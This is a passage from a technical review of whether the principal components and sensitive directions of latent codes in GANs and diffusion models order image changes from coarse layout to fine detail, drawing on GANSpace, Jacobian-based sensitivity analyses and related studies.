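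Another control would assign the 100 classes to 20 arbitrary groups of five. If the leading components predicted these groups as well as the real ones, the result would not depend on what the groups mean.

Researchers could also run the reverse test, which is missing from the DALL-E 2 figure, by training the probes on codes without their first k components. If the later components specifically carry fine distinctions, accuracy on groups should fall much more than accuracy on classes within them. If both remain high, the later components also contain the broad information found in the first k.

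Even then, a probe can find information that the decoder doesn't use. To test a generator, researchers would have to decode the truncated codes from several random starting points and have a separate classifier label the pictures. They could then calculate the same scores from those labels to see whether the right group appears at a smaller k than the right class, and whether the gap is wider than with random rotations.

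## Do the latent codes of GANs and diffusion models show the same order?

In GANs, the leading components tend to control the layout of a picture and the later ones its appearance. This order differs from the one in the DALL-E 2 account, where the leading components determine the type of object. The main evidence comes from *GANSpace*, in which Härkönen and colleagues ran PCA on several generators and looked at how each component changed the images. GANs suit this kind of study because, apart from a little added noise in StyleGAN, the generator always makes the same picture from the same code. There is less evidence for diffusion models, partly because it isn't obvious which of their numbers to analyse.

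### How GANSpace finds the components

StyleGAN's input z varies equally in every direction, but the small network that converts z into w can stretch some directions and shrink others. Härkönen and colleagues drew a million random z vectors, converted each into a w of 512 numbers, and ran PCA on the w vectors. To edit a picture, they added a multiple of one component to its w and ran the generator again.

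BigGAN, which can draw any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, has no w. Its z goes straight into the generator, along with a second vector that specifies the class. So the researchers ran PCA on the activations (the output values) of the generator's first linear layer and then looked for matching directions in z. If yⱼ is the activation vector produced by the code zⱼ, μ is the mean activation and vₖ is the kth component, the coordinate of yⱼ along that component is

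xⱼₖ = vₖᵀ(yⱼ − μ).

The matching direction uₖ is the one that best predicts the codes from these coordinates:

uₖ = argminᵤ Σⱼ ‖u xⱼₖ − zⱼ‖².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

uₖ = Σⱼ xⱼₖzⱼ / Σⱼ xⱼₖ².

This is a weighted sum of random codes, in which codes with high coordinates count positively and codes with low coordinates count negatively. Adding uₖ to a code moves the activations along vₖ. Since z is isotropic and the layer is linear, the directions are ordered by how much the layer stretches them, from most to least. The order therefore comes from the generator's weights, since the codes have no order of their own.

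PCA on BigGAN's later layers gave less useful controls, and for StyleGAN, PCA worked better on w than on activations deeper in the network.

### Layout before appearance

In every model that Härkönen and colleagues examined, only about the first 20 components made large changes to geometry or viewpoint. Later components changed the object's appearance, the background or small details without changing the layout.

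The cat experiment by Härkönen and colleagues shows this split most clearly. When they fixed the first eight components and varied the rest, the cat's pose and the camera angle stayed roughly the same while the cat's appearance and the background changed. When they varied the first eight and fixed the rest, the cat turned but its colours and general appearance held steady. They saw a similar split after the first five components in a car model, and after the first ten in BigGAN's ducks and StyleGAN's bedrooms.

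The eight random directions in the control produced no such split, but they also held far less variance. Another comparison partly addresses this problem. The researchers scaled up random directions of z until their effects were easy to see and viewed them one at a time, and each still mixed pose with appearance.

For the face model, they reported that the first 100 of the 512 components hold 85% of the variance, the first 200 hold 92.5%, and the first 400 hold 98.5%. So a component in the first hundred holds 0.85% on average, and one in the second hundred only 0.075%. They also truncated the codes of random faces to 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 and 100 components and decoded them. With 100 components, the images had nearly all the overall features of those decoded from all 512. The remaining 412 components made small but visible changes to shape and tone.

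This series is more informative about the very first components than the DALL-E 2 figure, which starts at 20 components. The order is only partly spatial. Layout comes before appearance, but the generator draws a complete face even from the mean code, so the images don't start blurred and gain high spatial frequencies later.

Härkönen and colleagues based their rule about the first 20 components on looking at traversals. They didn't report measurements that could test it, such as how far each component moves the head or the car and how much it changes the colours. Their examples suggest a tendency with many exceptions. The table shows some of the labels they gave to components, which they number from 0.

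| StyleGAN or StyleGAN2 model | Components 0 to 10 | Later components |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | rotation (0) | focal length (15), type of car (16), colour (22), car model (44), season (50) |
| Horses | rider (3) | colour (11) |
| Bedrooms | orientation (5) | bed shape (31) |
| Churches | direct sunlight (8) | direction of the sun (15), clouds (20) |
| Faces | gender (0), rotation with gender (1), hair colour (10) | wrinkles (20), white hair (57) |

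Rotation and orientation appear in early components, but the shape of a bed, which is also geometry, appears at component 31. In a landscape model, component 1 changes the scene to evening, which alters the light across the whole scene without moving the hills.

Most of these labels describe what a component does when it is applied to only some of the generator's layers. Different layers control different kinds of features, so the component may do more when applied to all of them. On the face model, for instance, component 0 changes apparent gender when applied to every layer, but adds or removes makeup when applied to layer 8 alone. A label such as "hair colour (10)" therefore describes one useful edit, and the component could rank around tenth because of something else it changes at other layers.

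### One kind of object at a time

These results can't confirm or refute a category order, because each analysis covers mostly one category. Each StyleGAN model in the study generates mostly one kind of thing, such as cars, cats or churches, so its codes don't have to specify the category. BigGAN can generate many kinds, but Härkönen and colleagues held its class vector fixed, so PCA on z could find only variation within a class.

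The BigGAN components seem largely independent of the class. Directions computed from pictures of huskies also worked on lighthouses, castles and barns, where component 0 still shifted the object sideways and component 6 still zoomed. Later components could change meaning between classes, so a direction that made the picture bluer might suggest winter in one class and night in another.

For a single kind of object, the closest thing to a category is a subtype, and the ranks are mixed. In the model trained on cars, the "type" direction is number 16 and the "car model" direction is number 44, both well after rotation. If coarse means category, the kind of car should come before the viewing angle. But whether a horse has a rider, which concerns what objects are in the picture, appears early, at component 3.

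The codes also lack the clusters we might expect if they encoded a tree of categories. Härkönen and colleagues plotted StyleGAN2 codes in w and found a single hump along each component, close to a bell curve, rather than the separate groups they had considered possible, such as faces with and without glasses. The coordinates were also almost independent. Any two of them shared at most 0.3 bits of information, compared with 6.9 to 8.7 bits in each one alone. A category can still lie along a single-humped direction, as apparent gender seems to.

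A better test would use a GAN that generates many kinds of objects from one code, without a separate class vector. Such GANs have been hard to train. In *A Good Image Generator Is What You Need for High-Resolution Video Synthesis*, Tian, Ren and colleagues (2021) trained StyleGAN2 without class labels on frames from videos of 101 sports and other activities. The model's FID was 45.63, against 7.85 for a model trained on dog faces (lower is better). Another test could vary BigGAN's class vector along with z, run PCA on the activations, and check whether the class appears in the leading components.

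### Entangled components and unstable ranks

In the face model, component 0 controls apparent gender fairly cleanly, but the next two components mix attributes. Component 1 combines gender with head rotation, and component 2 changes rotation, age, gender and background together. Applying component 1 to only the first three layers gives a purer rotation. Härkönen and colleagues link many such combinations to the training photographs. For example, making a car look sportier also puts it on an open road, as in an advertisement, and rotating a dog often opens its mouth.

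Faces also weaken the rule that layout comes first. The training photographs are aligned so that the head is always in the same place, which leaves the model little geometry to vary. The researchers found rotations in the first three components but no sideways shifts. When they randomised the first ten components of a face and fixed the rest, the person's identity changed along with the pose. The leading components of a cat code, by contrast, seem to turn the cat without changing which cat it is.

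The rank of an attribute also differs between models. In a StyleGAN model trained on FFHQ, a varied set of face photographs, Härkönen and colleagues picked component 44 for smiles and component 12 for glasses. In a model of the same design trained on pictures of celebrities, they picked component 14 for smiles and component 5 for glasses. These ranks are only a rough guide, because the researchers chose the directions by hand to match edits from earlier work, and several components can have similar effects. Still, the differences give little support to the idea that a smile is inherently a coarse or a fine property of a face.

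Leading and later components also differ in how far a code can move along them before the picture becomes unrealistic. For roughly the first ten components, the limit was 2 standard deviations from the mean. Component 37, which makes faces rounder, still worked at 20. Part of this difference could arise because a standard deviation is a shorter distance along a later component. If component 37 had a hundredth of the first component's variance, 20 of its standard deviations would cover the same distance as 2 of the first's. The researchers also pulled the code towards the mean beforehand and changed only five layers, which probably both helped.

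The wide range makes later components useful for editing, but it also puts some of the striking edits far outside the model's normal output. The codes roughly follow a bell curve, so a face 20 standard deviations from the mean would almost never occur by chance. A slider can therefore make a later component look more important than it is for the images the model ordinarily generates.

### A robot arm and a face

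The number of components that matter also depends on the subject. Tian and colleagues wanted to generate video by changing the code given to a fixed image generator, with each step a combination of the code's principal components. They compared a StyleGAN2 model of faces with one trained on videos of a robot arm pushing objects. In the robot model, 20 components held 85% of the variance, while the face model needed 100, the same number Härkönen and colleagues had found.

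Tian and colleagues then moved along each of the first 20 components. In the robot model, the first seven each changed several things at once, and the rest changed little. The face model's components mixed fewer changes together. The second changed the face's rotation, and the twentieth changed its smile.

A component's number is therefore a poor guide to the level of detail it controls. The eighth component makes only small changes to the robot scene, while the twentieth still adds a smile to a face. Early components may also affect small objects. In the generated robot videos, small objects in the background changed as the arm moved, which Tian and colleagues attribute to the entanglement of the few dominant components.

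They suspect that packing a scene into so few directions makes it harder to control its parts separately. The comparison covers only two subjects, so something else about the robot videos could also be the cause, such as their fixed camera or 64 × 64 pixel resolution. Resolution alone seems unlikely to explain it, since face models at two different resolutions both needed 100 components.

### From noise to a code in a diffusion model

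With a deterministic sampling method, a diffusion model's starting noise alone determines the picture. The noise is therefore a latent code, but it is isotropic, so PCA finds no order in it. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) showed in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* that the noise still contains usable directions. They found a direction that adds a smile by subtracting the average code of faces without a smile from the average code of faces with one. This took more than 200 labelled examples to work well in the noise, but only a few in the model's inner activations.

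An order does appear as the noise recedes. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) gives the covariance of a partly noisy input. That paper uses a scale on which t = 0 is pure noise and t = 1 is the clean image, with Σ for the covariance of clean image patches:

Cₜ = t²Σ + (1 − t)²I.

Here I is the identity matrix. A component with variance λ in the clean patches has variance t²λ + (1 − t)² in the noisy ones. For example, components with λ = 10 and λ = 0.1 both have variance 1 at t = 0. Their variances are 0.91 and 0.811 at t = 0.1, and 2.75 and 0.275 at t = 0.5, a ratio of ten to one. At t = 1, when the image is clean, the ratio is a hundred to one.

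The noising process changes the gaps between the components' variances but not their directions. PCA on half-noisy inputs therefore recovers the components of the clean data, which don't depend on what the model has learned.

Most current diffusion models work on an autoencoder's codes instead of pixels, so researchers can also analyse the clean codes. Two studies did this with plain-coloured images. *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models* (2025) represents 300 such images as vectors of four numbers. Three components accounted for over 99% of the variance, and the first seemed to represent brightness. *The Latent Color Subspace* (2026) similarly analyses 400 plain images with the autoencoder of FLUX, a newer generator. After each code was averaged over all positions in the image, three components accounted for 100% of the variance.

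Colour dominates these components because the images differed only in colour. The studies show where the autoencoders store colour, which is useful for editing, but not whether colour would be a leading component for ordinary photographs.

### The middle of the denoiser

According to *LatentGandr* (2026), diffusion models lack the clearly defined semantic directions found in GANs. The best-known exception is h-space, which Kwon and colleagues proposed as an editable code for diffusion models. Many diffusion models remove noise with a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image to a small grid with many numbers at each position and then enlarges it again. H-space consists of the activations at the smallest grid. In the face model that Haas and colleagues studied, this grid is 8 × 8 with 512 numbers at each position, or 32,768 numbers per denoising step.

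One reason to look in h-space is that the shrinking layers average out random noise. *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* (2026) offers a proof of this for independent noise, with the caveat that the result doesn't directly prove that meaning is concentrated there.

Haas and colleagues generated many random faces, saved these activations at every step, and ran PCA on each step separately. To make an edit, they took the component of the same rank from every step and added them during generation. This assumes that components of the same rank represent the same thing at every step. PCA doesn't guarantee that, because components with similar variances can swap ranks between steps and each component's sign is arbitrary.

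The method still produced recognisable edits. The two dominant components changed pose and gender, and others changed age or added a smile. The researchers compared the two dominant components with random directions of the same length, which is a fairer control than letting random directions take much shorter steps. The random directions made only minor changes, and larger steps quickly degraded the images.

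The diffusion model's leading components resemble those of the GAN face models. Nearly all of the interpretable ones made global changes, and the only local change Haas and colleagues observed was the smile. To open and close the eyes or raise the eyebrows, they had to look for the directions to which the denoiser's output is most sensitive, instead of those along which the activations vary most.

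This is loosely consistent with a coarse-to-fine order but doesn't test for one. For faces, the researchers show selected components with clear meanings, not a ranked series that includes the small ones. They found less interpretable components in models of churches and bedrooms, and attribute the difference to the alignment of the face photographs. If that is right, the clear results for faces may be due as much to how people cropped the pictures as to how diffusion models work.

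H-space also leaves out part of the image, because a U-Net has shortcuts that carry information past its narrowest point. When Haas and colleagues swapped the h-space activations of two pictures but kept the original noise, high-level features such as gender switched between the pictures, while the backgrounds stayed where they were. The components of h-space therefore could not account for everything in the picture.

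Some researchers now decompose h-space with sparse autoencoders instead of PCA. *CASL* (2026), for example, uses them to find features that match chosen concepts. Unlike principal components, these features aren't ranked by variance, so they have no order to interpret. But as *SCALEX* (2025) points out, a person still has to inspect each principal component to decide what it means.

### Transformers without a bottleneck

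Newer generators such as FLUX use transformers, which divide the image into patches and usually keep the grid the same size through all their layers. They have no direct equivalent of h-space, and PCA on their activations can give very different results from PCA on GANs. *Learning Representations to Guide Pixel Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses PCA to visualise the layers of a transformer that works directly on pixels, and reports high-frequency patterns and unclear contours at every layer of the plain version.

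Additional training changed this. REPA, a method that pushes one layer towards the activations of a pretrained vision encoder, made the layout of objects clearer near that layer, but the high-frequency patterns returned in later layers. The paper's own method kept contours clear through layers 3 to 8, while high frequencies dominated layers 9 to 12. So the most prominent variation can be fine texture, the reverse of a coarse-to-fine spatial order, and it can depend on the layer and the training method. However, these analyses compare patches, and a direction that distinguishes one part of a picture from another may not be the one that best distinguishes whole pictures.

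The share of variance in the leading components varies just as much. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* compares the features that three such models pass to the part that draws details. When little noise remained, it took 35 of the 768 directions to hold 90% of the variance in one model, 97 in another and 309 in the third. *Semantic State Reading for Joint Image–Semantic Diffusion Transformers* (2026) studies a model that generates a grid of semantic features together with the image. The first 16 components of those features hold 19.0% of their variance, only 5.5 percentage points more than the first 8.

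A small part of a transformer's activations also seems to carry much of the image's content. *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026) identifies a few entries with consistently huge values, which follow the outline of the main subject. Copying these entries from one image's generation process into another's moved the second image towards the first one's prompt. This isn't a PCA result, and entries can be large without varying much. But if these entries do vary much, they would weigh heavily in the leading components, which might then reflect the subject of the picture. A useful next test would be whether those components separate broad categories before narrow ones.

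### Fixing the prompt

Other recent methods look for the variation that remains once a user has chosen a prompt. In *SliderSpace*, Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025) generated about 5,000 images from a single prompt and ran PCA on their CLIP embeddings. For each component, they trained a small add-on to the diffusion model that shifts its images in that direction. These are therefore principal components of the images' CLIP embeddings, not of the diffusion model's own codes.

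The variances fell at different rates for different prompts. The 50th component for "person" varied about as much as the 20th for "waterfalls", so the same rank can again correspond to quite different amounts of variation. In a test on artistic styles, ten directions covered the range of styles about as well as 64 controls built by hand, and the gains levelled off at around 40. However, Gandikota and colleagues switched on three directions at random when they measured how diverse the images became. Their result supports the directions as a set, but it can't show whether the first are coarser than the rest.

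A fixed prompt gives the model the same embedding every time, so this input has no variance to analyse. *ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026) gets around this with gradients. It takes two images made from the same prompt and computes how the embedding of one word would have to change to move the model's prediction from the first image towards the second. After 10,000 such comparisons, it runs PCA on the resulting directions. For "elf", the aim is to find directions such as the one from Christmas helpers to armoured warriors.

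Skierś and colleagues checked the method on a toy model that draws squares, triangles and circles, where they knew which directions control size, colour and position. For squares, the space spanned by the components matched the true one with a precision and recall of 0.956. For circles, recall was 0.968 but precision was only 0.726, so the components also included directions outside the true space. This is a good test of whether the method finds the right space, but it doesn't test the order of the components, because two sets can span the same space in different orders.

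*Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (Garibi, Kamenetsky and colleagues, 2026) suggests that how fine a change looks can depend on which parts of the latent code PCA is applied to. The researchers studied an encoder that represents a person's face as a set of vectors, called tokens, which guide the image model FLUX. They computed the tokens of 70,000 photographs. PCA on all the tokens together gave coherent global changes, such as a shift in apparent age, but the directions often altered several parts of the face at once. PCA on a single token sometimes gave a very local change, such as eye colour, though for most tokens the effect was slight. When they applied PCA to just the tokens most relevant to the eyes, one principal component smoothly opened and closed the eyes.

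## Does a direction of large variance change the image most?

PCA alone can't show which directions change the image most, because it doesn't take the decoder into account. Direct measurements of GAN decoders show that the image is most sensitive along directions that roughly match the leading components. In at least one newer decoder, though, the image is most sensitive along the directions in which codes vary least.

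### How much a small step changes the picture

Let G be the decoder, z a code and δ a short step away from it. The picture then changes by approximately Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each pixel value changes with each number in the code. The squared size of the change is

‖G(z + δ) − G(z)‖² ≈ ‖Jδ‖² = δᵀJᵀJδ = δᵀHδ, where H = JᵀJ.

Like the covariance matrix C, H has one row and one column for each number in the code. For a step of length s along a unit vector v, the squared change in the image is about s² × vᵀHv, where vᵀHv is the decoder's sensitivity along v. One standard deviation along a principal component with eigenvalue λ is √λ, so for a step of that length the squared change is about λ × vᵀHv, the variance times the sensitivity. Mathematicians call H the pullback metric because it carries a measure of distance between images back to the codes.

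Suppose the first component has variance 4 and sensitivity 1, and the second has variance 1 and sensitivity 9. One standard deviation is 2 units along the first and 1 unit along the second, so the squared changes are 2² × 1 = 4 and 1² × 9 = 9. The first component explains 80% of the variance of the codes, but with a linear decoder it would account for only 4/13, or 31%, of the variance of the images. If the second component's sensitivity were 3 instead of 9, it would change the image more over equal distances (3 against 1), but the first would change it more over one standard deviation (4 against 3).

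The variance also depends on the units of the code. If we multiply the second coordinate of every code by 10 and build a decoder that first divides it by 10, every picture stays the same. The second component's variance rises from 1 to 100, so PCA now ranks it first, but its sensitivity falls from 9 to 0.09, and the product of variance and sensitivity is still 9.

The eigenvectors of H rank directions by sensitivity alone. They are also the right singular vectors of J, and *A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement* (2018) shows that a tiny step along the first one changes the output more than an equal step in any other direction.

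This ranking matches PCA on the images exactly in one simple case. *Analyzing Generative Models by Manifold Entropic Metrics* (2024) considers a linear decoder built from the principal components of the data, with codes scaled to have variance 1 in every direction. Each column of J is then an eigenvector of the image covariance, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, so H has those eigenvalues on its diagonal. H therefore gives the full order of the images' components, which PCA on the codes would not find because every direction has the same variance. With a nonlinear decoder, J varies from code to code, so researchers have to compute H at many codes and check whether the results agree.

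### Sensitivity in seven families of GAN

Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and Its Applications*, did this for seven families of GAN, from the early DCGAN to BigGAN and StyleGAN2. They measured image differences with LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in the first few layers of a pretrained vision network. LPIPS matches people's judgments of similarity better than a direct comparison of pixels does. The formula for H stays the same, except that J now includes the vision network as well as the generator.

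The eigenvalues of H, computed at 100 to 1,000 random codes per model, spanned 5 to 10 orders of magnitude, and a few large ones dominated. 99% of the total sensitivity came from 10 of 256 directions in BigGAN and from 7 of the 512 directions of z in a StyleGAN2 face model.

Such extreme differences are easy to miss, because a random direction mixes all the eigenvectors and its sensitivity is a weighted average of all the eigenvalues. Wang and Ponce show that the variance of this average across random directions is only 2/(n + 2) times the variance of the eigenvalues, where n is the length of the code. For BigGAN's code of 256 numbers, the standard deviation is about 11 times smaller. Someone who tries random directions one at a time will therefore see changes of roughly similar size and may conclude that all directions matter about equally.

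The sensitive directions were also similar in different parts of the code space. Wang and Ponce took the eigenvectors of H at one code, measured the sensitivity along them at another, and correlated the results with the second code's own eigenvalues. On a logarithmic scale, the mean correlation was 0.934 in BigGAN and lower in the StyleGAN models, at 0.62 to 0.73 for z and 0.87 to 0.90 for w. The logarithmic correlation mostly measures whether the sensitivity along a direction keeps its order of magnitude. On a linear scale, where the largest eigenvalues count for much more, BigGAN's mean was only 0.658, so the relative strength of the top few directions varies considerably from picture to picture.

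The top directions in BigGAN's noise input turned an animal's head and changed the animal's size and distance from the viewer. Lower-ranked directions changed the background, the shading or barely visible details. In the face models, the top directions turned the head and changed the person's sex and age. The first direction in a StyleGAN2 cat model moved the cat closer or farther away, the fourth also changed the number of cats, and the tenth darkened the fur.

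Part of this apparent coarse-to-fine order follows from the method, because a ranking by image change must put subtle changes last, whatever they are. The more informative result is that pose and distance came before colour and background, since changing the background can also alter most of the picture.

The choice of image distance made little difference to H. When Wang and Ponce replaced LPIPS with the squared pixel difference or another standard similarity measure, the entries of the new H matrices correlated with the old ones at about 0.94 to 0.99. The choice mattered much more for a GAN that generates piano music, where two measures of sound gave a correlation of only about 0.53. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) warns that a pullback metric has the same weaknesses as the distance used to compute it. If that distance comes from an ordinary classifier,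 for example, H may assign high sensitivity to tiny changes that fool classifiers but mean nothing to people.

### Why principal components often match in GANs

PCA on a hidden layer is closely related to H. Suppose z is isotropic with variance 1, and f is the layers between z and the hidden layer. Near a given code, the covariance of the hidden layer's activations is approximately J_f J_fᵀ, where J_f is the Jacobian of f. Its eigenvectors are the directions that f stretches most. *Do Not Escape From the Manifold* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proves this equivalence for PCA on activations in a small neighbourhood of one code.

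The variance in a hidden layer reflects what the earlier layers have done to z. It contains no information about the later layers, which could in principle flatten the leading component and magnify a minor one. In BigGAN, however, Wang and Ponce found that the later layers also strongly stretch the directions that the first few layers stretch most. This agreement disappeared in a copy of the network with shuffled weights, so it seems to result from training.

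They conclude that the leading components Härkönen and colleagues found in GANs roughly correspond to the top eigenvectors of H. The match is approximate partly because PCA on a hidden layer pools codes from the whole space, while H describes the region around one code.

In StyleGAN's face model, 7 directions of z held 99% of the sensitivity, but in w it took 153 directions to reach the same share. Much of this unevenness therefore comes from the small network between z and w, and PCA on w can detect it as variance. In the cat model, the count rose only from 8 in z to 23 in w, so the layers after w still treat its directions very differently. By this measure, variance in w should be a better guide to image change for the faces than for the cats.

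A component can also point partly in a direction that doesn't change the image. Adding such a direction to one that turns a head gives a direction that still turns the head, but more slowly. Two directions can therefore be far apart in the code space and have the same effect, and a component's large variance may come mostly from the part with no effect. Wang and Ponce tested this on directions that other researchers had found in a GAN trained on faces. When they kept only the parts within the top 60 eigenvectors, the edits looked almost the same.

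### What 185 people noticed

The directions that change an image most according to LPIPS might not be the ones people notice, so Wang and Ponce showed edited pictures from four GANs to 185 participants recruited online. In each trial, the researchers changed five random images along the same direction and asked whether the participant saw a change, how large it was, how similar the five changes were, and how hard they were to describe. The directions came from the top 10 eigenvectors, the bottom 10, and a middle group of random directions at right angles to the top 15.

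| | Top 10 | Random, outside the top 15 | Bottom 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who saw a change | 93.5% | 89.8% | 48.5% |
| Size of the change (0 to 100%) | 70.3% | 66.8% | 61.5% |
| Consistency across the five images (1 to 9) | 6.72 | 6.42 | 6.12 |
| Difficulty of describing it (1 to 9) | 4.91 | 4.82 | 5.69 |

The steps along the top directions were 5 to 10 times shorter than the others. If the image were equally sensitive to all directions, the squared effect of these shorter steps would have been 25 to 100 times smaller, so the advantage of the top directions over equal distances must be much larger than it appears in the table. Only people who saw a change rated its size and consistency. This probably inflates the ratings for the bottom directions, since their faintest edits received no rating.

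People found the top directions no easier to describe than the middle group, and the small difference in the table could be due to chance. Evidently, a direction can change the picture a lot without changing it in a simple way. The result is surprising because each direction in the middle group is a random mixture of many eigenvectors, which one would expect to be harder to describe.

Peebles and colleagues had searched BigGAN for directions with separate effects and labelled those that made sense to them. Wang and Ponce found that all but one of the labelled directions had more than 95% of their squared length in the span of the top 10 eigenvectors of H. The directions without a clear meaning averaged about 10%. So directions that people can interpret tend to be sensitive, but the participants' answers show that sensitivity alone doesn't make a direction easy to interpret.

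### Decoders that are most sensitive where codes vary least

*Information Is Not Implementation* (2026) compares variance and sensitivity more directly. It studies decoders that rebuild images from the features of pretrained vision encoders, which represent an image as a set of vectors. It sorts the principal directions of these vectors into twelve bands of about 64 directions each, from highest to lowest variance. It then shifts the vectors slightly within one band at a time and measures the change in the decoded image relative to the squared length of the shift.

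Which variance band the decoder is most sensitive to can depend on the encoder. With features from DINOv2-B, an encoder trained without labels, the decoder was 51 times as sensitive to the lowest-variance band as to the highest. With features from MAE-B, an encoder trained to fill in missing parts of images, the decoder was most sensitive to the highest-variance band, and its sensitivity to the other bands was 27% to 43% of that.

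The figure of 51 applies to steps of equal length. If the lowest band's variance were less than 1/51 of the highest band's, the lowest band would still matter less in the pictures the decoder normally produces. But a traversal with equal steps would make the last components seem to control the image.

*Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) describes one way such sensitivity can arise. If the codes of real images occupy a thin region of a large space, many directions lead out of that region, and the decoder can be extremely sensitive along them. Few codes in training are displaced in those directions, so training does little to limit the decoder's response. Small amounts of noise in the codes then produce obvious flaws in the picture. A late component may therefore have a large effect because changing it damages the image, even if it encodes nothing useful.

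Even among directions that do encode something, those the decoder is most sensitive to may control fine detail. In *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space*, a study of which training images latent diffusion models memorise, Rao, Qu and Moyer (2025) observe that the largest singular values of the autoencoder's decoder Jacobian appear to correspond to fine, high-frequency changes in the pixels. They offer this as an impression and don't report a measurement. In the GAN results, by contrast, the most sensitive directions turned heads and moved objects.

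In *Geometric Decoupling*, Liang, Chen and Lai (2026) studied the diffusion models Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. They compared how strongly the model stretches the space around a code with the amount of high-frequency detail in the change along the most sensitive direction. For ordinary prompts in Stable Diffusion 3.5, the rank correlation was 0.84. However, a larger change of any kind would raise their measure of detail, so the correlation would be better evidence if they had divided the high-frequency part by the total.

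### Longer steps and sudden boundaries

H describes only the immediate surroundings of a code, and traversals usually go much farther. *PMosFM* (2026), a paper on generating physical simulations, gives a limit on the resulting error. For a step d, the true squared change differs from dᵀHd by at most

LK‖d‖³ + (L²/4)‖d‖⁴.

Here K is the largest factor by which the Jacobian stretches any step, and L bounds how sharply the decoder's output curves along the step. Doubling the step multiplies the estimate by 4 but the first error term by 8. The error bound is the same for all steps of a given length, so it is largest relative to the estimate in the directions with the smallest sensitivity. Even if a small step in one of these directions barely changes the image, a larger step may change it a lot.

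In *Beyond Local Linearity*, Szymkowiak, Pałubicki and Adamczewski (2026) measured how quickly such estimates fail by adding random changes of increasing size to images and comparing the response of several encoders with the local prediction. The two agreed for small changes. As the changes grew, the response exceeded the prediction, reached a peak relative to it, and then fell back. Encoders with random weights had no such peak. Decoders map codes to images, while encoders map images to codes, so decoders may follow a different pattern. Still, the results show that the error can change direction as the step grows.

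Choi and colleagues moved codes up to 12 units through the w space of a StyleGAN2 face model. The faces deteriorated badly along the first two components of a PCA on the whole space, but stayed much more realistic along directions computed around each code. The researchers conclude that w is warped, so the directions in which codes vary most differ from place to place. This is compatible with the fairly high correlations Wang and Ponce found for w, because those correlations describe how the later layers turn w into a picture, while the warping comes from how the earlier layers turn z into w.

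The largest failures occur in diffusion models. In *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models*, Lobashev, Guskov and colleagues (2025) used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate 60,000 pictures from mixtures of three random noise inputs, all with the same prompt. They repeated this with two more sets of three inputs. They then used distances between CLIP embeddings to map how quickly the pictures' content changed across the flat slice of noise space defined by each set.

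The slices contained distinct regions, called phases by analogy with ice and water. Inside a phase, the picture changed gradually, and the smoothest path between two pictures was almost a straight line. At the boundaries, the picture could switch between a lion and a mountain when the inputs differed by only about 0.00001. Magnifying a boundary revealed more boundaries of the same kind, down to the smallest differences the model's number format could represent.

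A local measure does not reveal such a boundary from a distance. If H is computed well inside the lion region, it may correctly predict that a small step changes the image only a little, but give no sign that the mountain region is nearby. Lobashev and colleagues argue that no finite sensitivity describes the model's behaviour at the boundary itself.

They explain this with a one-dimensional model in which the data form two narrow clusters, at −1 and 1, and the noise forms a single broad one. Generation has to split the noise in the middle. Near the end of the process, points close to 0 separate at the rate

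(β/2)(1 + (1 − σ²)/σ⁴),

where σ is the width of each cluster and β sets the speed of the process. For σ = 0.5 the rate is 6.5β, and for σ = 0.1 it is about 4,950β. If lions and mountains form separate clusters with few pictures in between, some nearby inputs must end up far apart.

The boundaries also depend on how one compares the pictures. When Lobashev and colleagues replaced CLIP with a network trained to recover the inputs from the pixels, the network distinguished all the pictures and the map became smooth. They also built paths from a local metric like Wang and Ponce's, based on CLIP embeddings. These paths averaged 73.6 in length in CLIP's space, the same as straight lines, but turned much more often. Lobashev and colleagues attribute the turns to noise in their estimates of the Jacobian, so the comparison partly tests how well one can compute H for a diffusion model.

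Liang and colleagues found uneven paths in newer models too. With ordinary prompts, the largest jump along a path between two noise inputs was about twice the average step. With prompts for impossible things, such as a melting chair or a flying penguin, the paths were 18% longer overall. They also examined how quickly the most sensitive direction rotates between neighbouring codes. Where it rotates quickly, a fixed direction soon stops being the one that changes the image most.

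### Equal changes in the picture

One remedy is to choose each step by its effect on the image. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, did this in experiments on macaque visual cortex. They first used a neuron's firing to guide a search for BigGAN codes whose images activated it strongly. From the final code, they moved along eigenvectors of H, searching each one for codes whose images lay at fixed LPIPS distances from the starting image, up to 0.40. This made the size of the change comparable across directions, so that differences in the neuron's response would depend mainly on what had changed.

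Of the 1,088 directions they analysed this way, 445 (41%) significantly affected the neuron's firing. The share was 51.8% after searches that had raised the firing rate strongly and 23.6% after searches that had raised it less. So two pictures that differ by a given amount according to LPIPS can produce very different or nearly equal firing in a particular neuron, depending on the direction and the starting picture.

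BigGAN's code consists of a class vector and a noise vector, each with 128 numbers. Wang and Ponce also computed eigenvectors separately for the block of H that belongs to each vector. Changing the class vector often turned one kind of object into another, while changing the noise vector altered properties such as pose and size.

The 2021 measurements suggest that, for steps of equal length, category changes the image more than noise does. Accounting for 99% of the sensitivity took 29 directions in the noise part alone, 8 in the class part alone, and only 10 in the two together, which would be hard to explain unless the class directions held most of the total. A ranking by sensitivity would therefore put category before pose. The order could still be different among the pictures BigGAN normally makes, because it also depends on how far apart the class vectors lie, which H does not measure.

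## Why would leading components be coarse, and when would they not be?

A broad distinction usually applies to more images than a narrow one, which by itself makes it more likely to appear in the leading components. In a collection of animals and vehicles, the difference between the two groups affects every code, while the difference between cats and dogs affects only some. Variance is averaged over the whole collection, so a distinction that applies to few images contributes little unless it moves their codes a long way.

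Suppose a distinction applies to a share p of the images. It moves half of those codes a distance b one way along some direction and the other half the same distance the opposite way, and it leaves all other codes at zero. The variance along that direction is then

p × b² + (1 − p) × 0² = pb².

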